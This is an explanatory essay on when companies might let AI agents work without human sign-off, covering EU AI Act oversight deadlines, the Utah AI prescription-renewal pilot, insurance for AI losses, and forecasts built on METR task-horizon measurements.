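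The EU has postponed the AI Act's human oversight duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. From December 2027, a company that automates hiring will need trained people with the power to intervene. Ordinary invoice processing isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so a company could automate it without taking any steps to comply with Article 14.

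Lawyers and doctors also have personal duties. In American federal courts, a lawyer must sign every filing. By signing, the lawyer certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that the legal arguments have a proper basis. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) says that how much checking an AI tool needs depends on the tool and the task. A better tool can therefore save a lawyer some checking, but the lawyer is still responsible for the filing.

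The Utah Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot. In a letter quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*, the board argues that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, because patients who renew without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. If the board is right, the AI's agreement with doctors on renewals isn't enough, since a doctor might also have noticed that the patient needed a different drug.

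The state refused, and its handling of the pilot shows that such duties can change. Utah promised not to discipline doctors merely because their names appear on AI renewals. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. But Holland & Knight points out that Utah's newer agreements neither protect companies and doctors from lawsuits nor lower the professional standard of care, so a doctor could still be sued over a prescription they never saw.

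A legal requirement for human sign-off can also produce very little oversight. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Daria Hvizdalova of the software company Make suggests that if people approve 99% of what an AI system proposes, the control is probably a rubber stamp. But people would be right to approve 99% of a very accurate system's proposals, so checking whether they catch planted errors is a better test.

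### Why insurance is hard to buy

Insurance replaces a small chance of a ruinous loss with a regular premium, which could make a company willing to drop human sign-off. But some insurers are moving away from covering AI losses. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, began offering them optional clauses that exclude losses from generative AI. A company with such a clause in its liability policy might itself have to pay for a chatbot's false statements.

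Specialists have started to sell separate insurance for AI systems. In 2025 the insurance start-up Armilla launched a policy through the Lloyd's of London market that pays for certain losses when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. If a chatbot falls from 95% correct answers to 85%, the policy may cover the resulting claims. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, created AIUC-1, a standard that addresses agents' security, reliability and other risks, and links certification to insurance. Insurers can use tests like these to judge which agents look safer, but the tests can't replace a history of claims when insurers set premiums.

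Researchers at Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims from 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars with those of human drivers. They found two claims for bodily injury, while human drivers would have had about 26 over the same distance. Insurers can use figures like these because the cars were already driving without anyone at the wheel.

Supervised agents produce less useful data, because a person stops many of the mistakes before they cost anything. Suppose an insurer knows that a company processed 10,000 invoices with an agent and that eight serious mistakes got past the clerk, at $5,000 each. These two invented histories would look the same in the claims record:

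| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's mistakes | 20 | 80 |
| Share the clerk caught | 60% | 90% |
| Loss with the clerk | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Loss without the clerk | $100,000 | $400,000 |

The insurer can't work out from eight claims what premium to charge if the clerk leaves. The company could help by recording every correction, as Doctronic must when doctors disagree with its software. Even then, the insurer wouldn't know how many mistakes had gone unnoticed, or whether fraudsters would try harder once nobody was checking.

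Insurers also depend on their customers' losses happening at different times. If 1,000 companies each have an independent 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a year, the insurer expects claims of $1 million and will almost never pay more than $3 million. If all 1,000 use the same AI model and a single flaw would affect them all at once, the expected loss is still $1 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $100 million. Limiting each payout or spreading the cover across different models would help, but would mean less protection for customers or more work for the insurer.

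### Could a general-purpose agent qualify?

The taxis and the eye test both have a narrow scope, measurable results, a safe way to stop or hand over, and a company that answers for harm. Utah's pilots try to create the same conditions. A company can give a general-purpose model a narrow scope by limiting what the agent may do. ITPro gives the example of an invoice agent that may settle only differences within an agreed tolerance. The underlying model might also be able to answer legal and medical questions, but the company only has to test it on invoices.

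An assistant that handles whatever a manager sends it has no such limits, and a good record at booking flights would be weak evidence that it comments well on contracts. The company could approve one type of task at a time, much as Waymo adds one area at a time. It would then have a collection of narrow agents, perhaps all running on the same model, and anything outside the approved list would still need a person.

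Results are fairly easy to measure when a supplier complains about a wrong payment. They are much harder to measure for a legal memo or a business strategy, where a mistake may surface years later and experts may disagree about whether it was one. Agreement with experts can be measured instead, as in Utah, but this assumes the experts' habits are correct. If doctors routinely renew a drug that patients should have stopped taking, software that copies them will still score well.

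Which fallback is safe also depends on the task. An agent can leave a draft payment until Monday, but it would miss the deadline if it held a legal filing due at midnight. An agent that stops halfway through a payroll run may leave half the staff unpaid. A taxi that can stop safely on a city street may be in danger if it stops on a freeway.

Companies can usually name someone who is responsible for what an AI agent does. Jerry Caviston of the data company Archive360 argues in ITPro that this must be the organisation that deploys the agent, because it decides what the agent may access. But an outside client who loses money on an agent's advice may have to prove who was at fault, and the model's developer may have limited its liability by contract.

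General-purpose models also change often. Mello worries about "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to a system after approval without the same scrutiny. Moving an invoice agent to a new model raises this problem even if its permitted task doesn't change. A clean record on thousands of invoices is evidence only about the version that processed them, so the company would have to go back to checking at least a sample whenever it switched models.

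## When do forecasters expect AI systems to work unsupervised?

Few forecasters have given a date for when AI systems will work unsupervised. Most predict what the systems will be able to do, usually in software, and their dates run from 2027 to the late 2030s. Predictions of what companies will let the systems do alone are rarer and vaguer. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, published in Faster, Please!, argues that a new record on a test of autonomy won't by itself persuade companies to hand over control.

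The table lists the main dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* provides those for eight-hour tasks, from a survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) and the general public in April and May 2026. Each is the year by which the median respondent saw a 50% chance of AI reaching the milestone. Aigazine reports the same panel's forecast of AI use at work. AI Productivity (2026) gives the spring forecasts for an "automated coder" from the AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group defines an automated coder as a system so useful that an AI company would rather fire all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

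| Event | Forecaster | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | AI Futures Project, main forecast | Mid-2028 | Capability |
| Automated coder | Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | Mid-2030 | Capability |
| Automated AI researcher | OpenAI | March 2028 | Capability |
| 80% success on 8-hour software tasks | Superforecasters | 2028 | Capability |
| 80% success on 8-hour software tasks | Experts | 2030 | Capability |
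| 80% success on 8-hour software tasks | General public | 2037 | Capability |
| AI assists with 18% of American work hours, up from 4.1% | Experts | 2030 | Use |
| More repeatable work moves from sign-off to supervision | Sagar Shah, McKinsey | September 2028 to September 2029 | Permission |

OpenAI's date is the company's own target, not a neutral forecast. Shah's is the only one that concerns what AI systems will be allowed to do, and he still expects a person to keep watching them.

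The AI Futures Project has become more alarmed since spring. In November, after METR reported that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Kokotajlo wrote that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that its overall forecasts add its own adjustments to its models' results, so its dates partly reflect personal judgment.

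### Extending the trend to a 40-hour task

The best 80% horizon that METR had measured by May 2026 was 3 hours 6 minutes, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. If the horizon doubles every d months, it will reach a 40-hour working week after

d × log₂(40 / 3.1) ≈ 3.7d

months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, which gives July 2028. Growth has been faster recently. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, estimate that the 50% horizon has doubled every 129 days since 2023. At one doubling every four months, the 80% horizon would reach 40 hours around August 2027.

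Malo and colleagues also project that the 80% horizon will reach a working month of 167 hours between September 2028 and August 2030. Starting from the May record would give a range of April 2028 to September 2029. Their dates are later partly because they left out Mythos Preview, whose 50% horizon was too long for METR's tasks to measure reliably.

METR published new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is probably a 50% horizon, METR's usual headline figure, so the 80% horizon would be much shorter. A doubling time of 3.6 months would bring the August 2027 date forward to June. But METR has added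 longer and more open-ended tasks, so it may be wrong to extend the new trend from the May figure.

Growth could also slow. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of developers' spending on computing. Developers could then no longer multiply that part of the budget as quickly as when it was small. The November figure shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

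A 40-hour horizon at 80% success would still leave one task in five undone or done wrong. A company that delegated 50 such tasks a year could expect to lose ten weeks' worth of work, and reaching 99% would take much longer. METR's tasks are also mostly software, and few are long. After METR (2026) enlarged its set in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks involve no other people or agents and that mistakes rarely carry a penalty. Paying invoices involves both other people and penalties for mistakes, so an agent that does well on METR's tasks could still fail at it.

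The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects much slower growth than the trend. An eight-hour horizon is only 1.4 doublings above the May record, so at the two doubling times AI systems would reach it in October 2026 or February 2027, years before the experts' forecast of 2030. Many panellists probably answered before METR published that record, when the best figure was 1.5 hours, but even from there eight hours was only 10 to 17 months away on trend. The panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 already look too low. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours by then, and Mythos Preview came close to that before the survey closed.

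The panel's dates for professions in general are much later. The institute asked about AI that could outperform a professional in the top 10% of every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks and at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median date is 2050.

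### Slower progress on real work

Results from inside AI companies suggest the 80% horizon is much shorter on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. We can fit METR's kind of curve to these rates by treating the groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

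| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. This calculation is rough because it uses only two points for each curve and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the tasks OpenAI reported on. But Naam reaches similar conclusions from more of the data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear requests and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts.

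If both are right, agents' ability to finish some long tasks is improving faster than their reliability on short ones. That helps a researcher who can discard bad attempts, but not a company that wants to stop checking the work. The 80% horizon would have to double 7.2 times to grow from 16 minutes to 40 hours. Even at METR's pace, that would take until March 2029 or the end of 2030, depending on the doubling time.

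Naam's comparison probably makes benchmarks look worse than they are. He estimates that they overstate the horizon 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google. But METR times people who are new to the task, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume experts that fast, the 33-fold gap would shrink to about three-fold, or less than two doublings.

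Less than a year and a half before its target date, OpenAI says that people remain central to its research. Its agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training but only 35% of those that involved launching it.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the Princeton reliability study, expect AI to spread slowly regardless of benchmark results. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around it. Developers first have to turn a capable model into a dependable product, and companies then have to reorganise their work. Rabanser and colleagues treat reliability as part of the product stage, so even a reliable agent would still face the later delays, including legal ones.

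Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to keep control. They think that as AI does more of the work, more jobs will consist of deciding what it should do and monitoring it. They argue that poorly controlled systems make too many costly errors to be good business, so companies will choose to pay for control. They don't assume that AI will stay weak.

The strongest reply is that AI may itself speed up the slow parts. If agents can do AI research, they can work on their own reliability and write the software and tests each company needs before deploying them. The best evidence comes from METR, which sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that they concluded Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about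 80% of the speed-up.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR ruled out extra computing power as the explanation, but Naam cites economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Mother Jones quotes Anthropic's response to the report, in which co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research.

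The speed-up is also in scores on well-specified tests, and reliability research involves more than raising those scores. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and that its staff judged none of the tests useful. Designing good tests is a large part of checking whether an agent is reliable. Agents could still help with the rest, for example by running an invoice agent on thousands of old invoices and fixing whatever goes wrong.

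Faster research shortens deployment only as far as research is what takes the time. Suppose a company needs 12 months of software work and testing before it can trust an invoice agent alone, and another 12 months for audits, negotiations with its insurer and a full financial year of live results. If AI does the first part s times as fast, the total in months is

T = 12 + 12/s

Doubling the speed of the first part cuts the total from 24 months to 18, and a tenfold speed-up cuts it to about 13, but no speed-up can bring it below 12. The reply is therefore strongest where simulations can replace live experience. An auditor might accept a simulated year-end, but no simulation can show what fraudsters will try next year.

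### What would change each side's mind

The two camps tend to look at different evidence. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania, who regards AI as a normal technology, says that his side prefers market indicators while the other listens to people in the industry. One of his critics points to the exponential growth in capability measures such as METR's. Each side can therefore see its view confirmed by its own figures for years.

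Some forecasters have said what would count against their views. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that unpredictable failures would be unimportant if accuracy were nearly perfect. With Rabanser, they also leave open whether general methods such as reinforcement learning will improve every aspect of reliability, or whether each will need painstaking work of its own. Their case would be weaker if a new generation of AI systems became more consistent and better at recognising its errors without work aimed specifically at those problems.

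In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of AI that fully automates AI research arriving in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate. Without a deliberate slowdown in development, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. Malo and colleagues, who warn that customers may start building software instead of buying it, count a longer doubling time as evidence against rising capability. They would also give up the strong form of their warning if agents kept improving over the next decade but customers kept buying software as before. That condition is useful because it covers what companies do with capable agents as well as how capable the agents are.

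### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because he thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years. Ten years later, hospitals still train radiologists. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He had gone from predicting that AI would read scans better than radiologists to suggesting that new radiologists would not be needed, although their job includes much else.

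Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 was too low. In January she predicted the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year, giving a median of 24 hours and an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. Within weeks METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for Claude Opus 4.5, the leader when she made her forecast. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called her forecasts much too conservative, although the new estimate had a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) warned in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the measurements were so noisy that the apparent acceleration might not be real. If the working-week horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra in November is a 50% horizon, it is near the top of Cotra's range.

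Simple extrapolation has also underestimated progress. Malo and colleagues fitted a trend to the leading models released before February 2025 and compared it with the eight that followed. All eight exceeded the trend, typically by a factor of 3.6.

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, predicted some advances too early and others too late. Naam points out that it had agents completing software tasks by now that would take a person several months, while METR's latest figure is about a week. But Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the doubling of research speed METR found at Anthropic came several months earlier than in the scenario.
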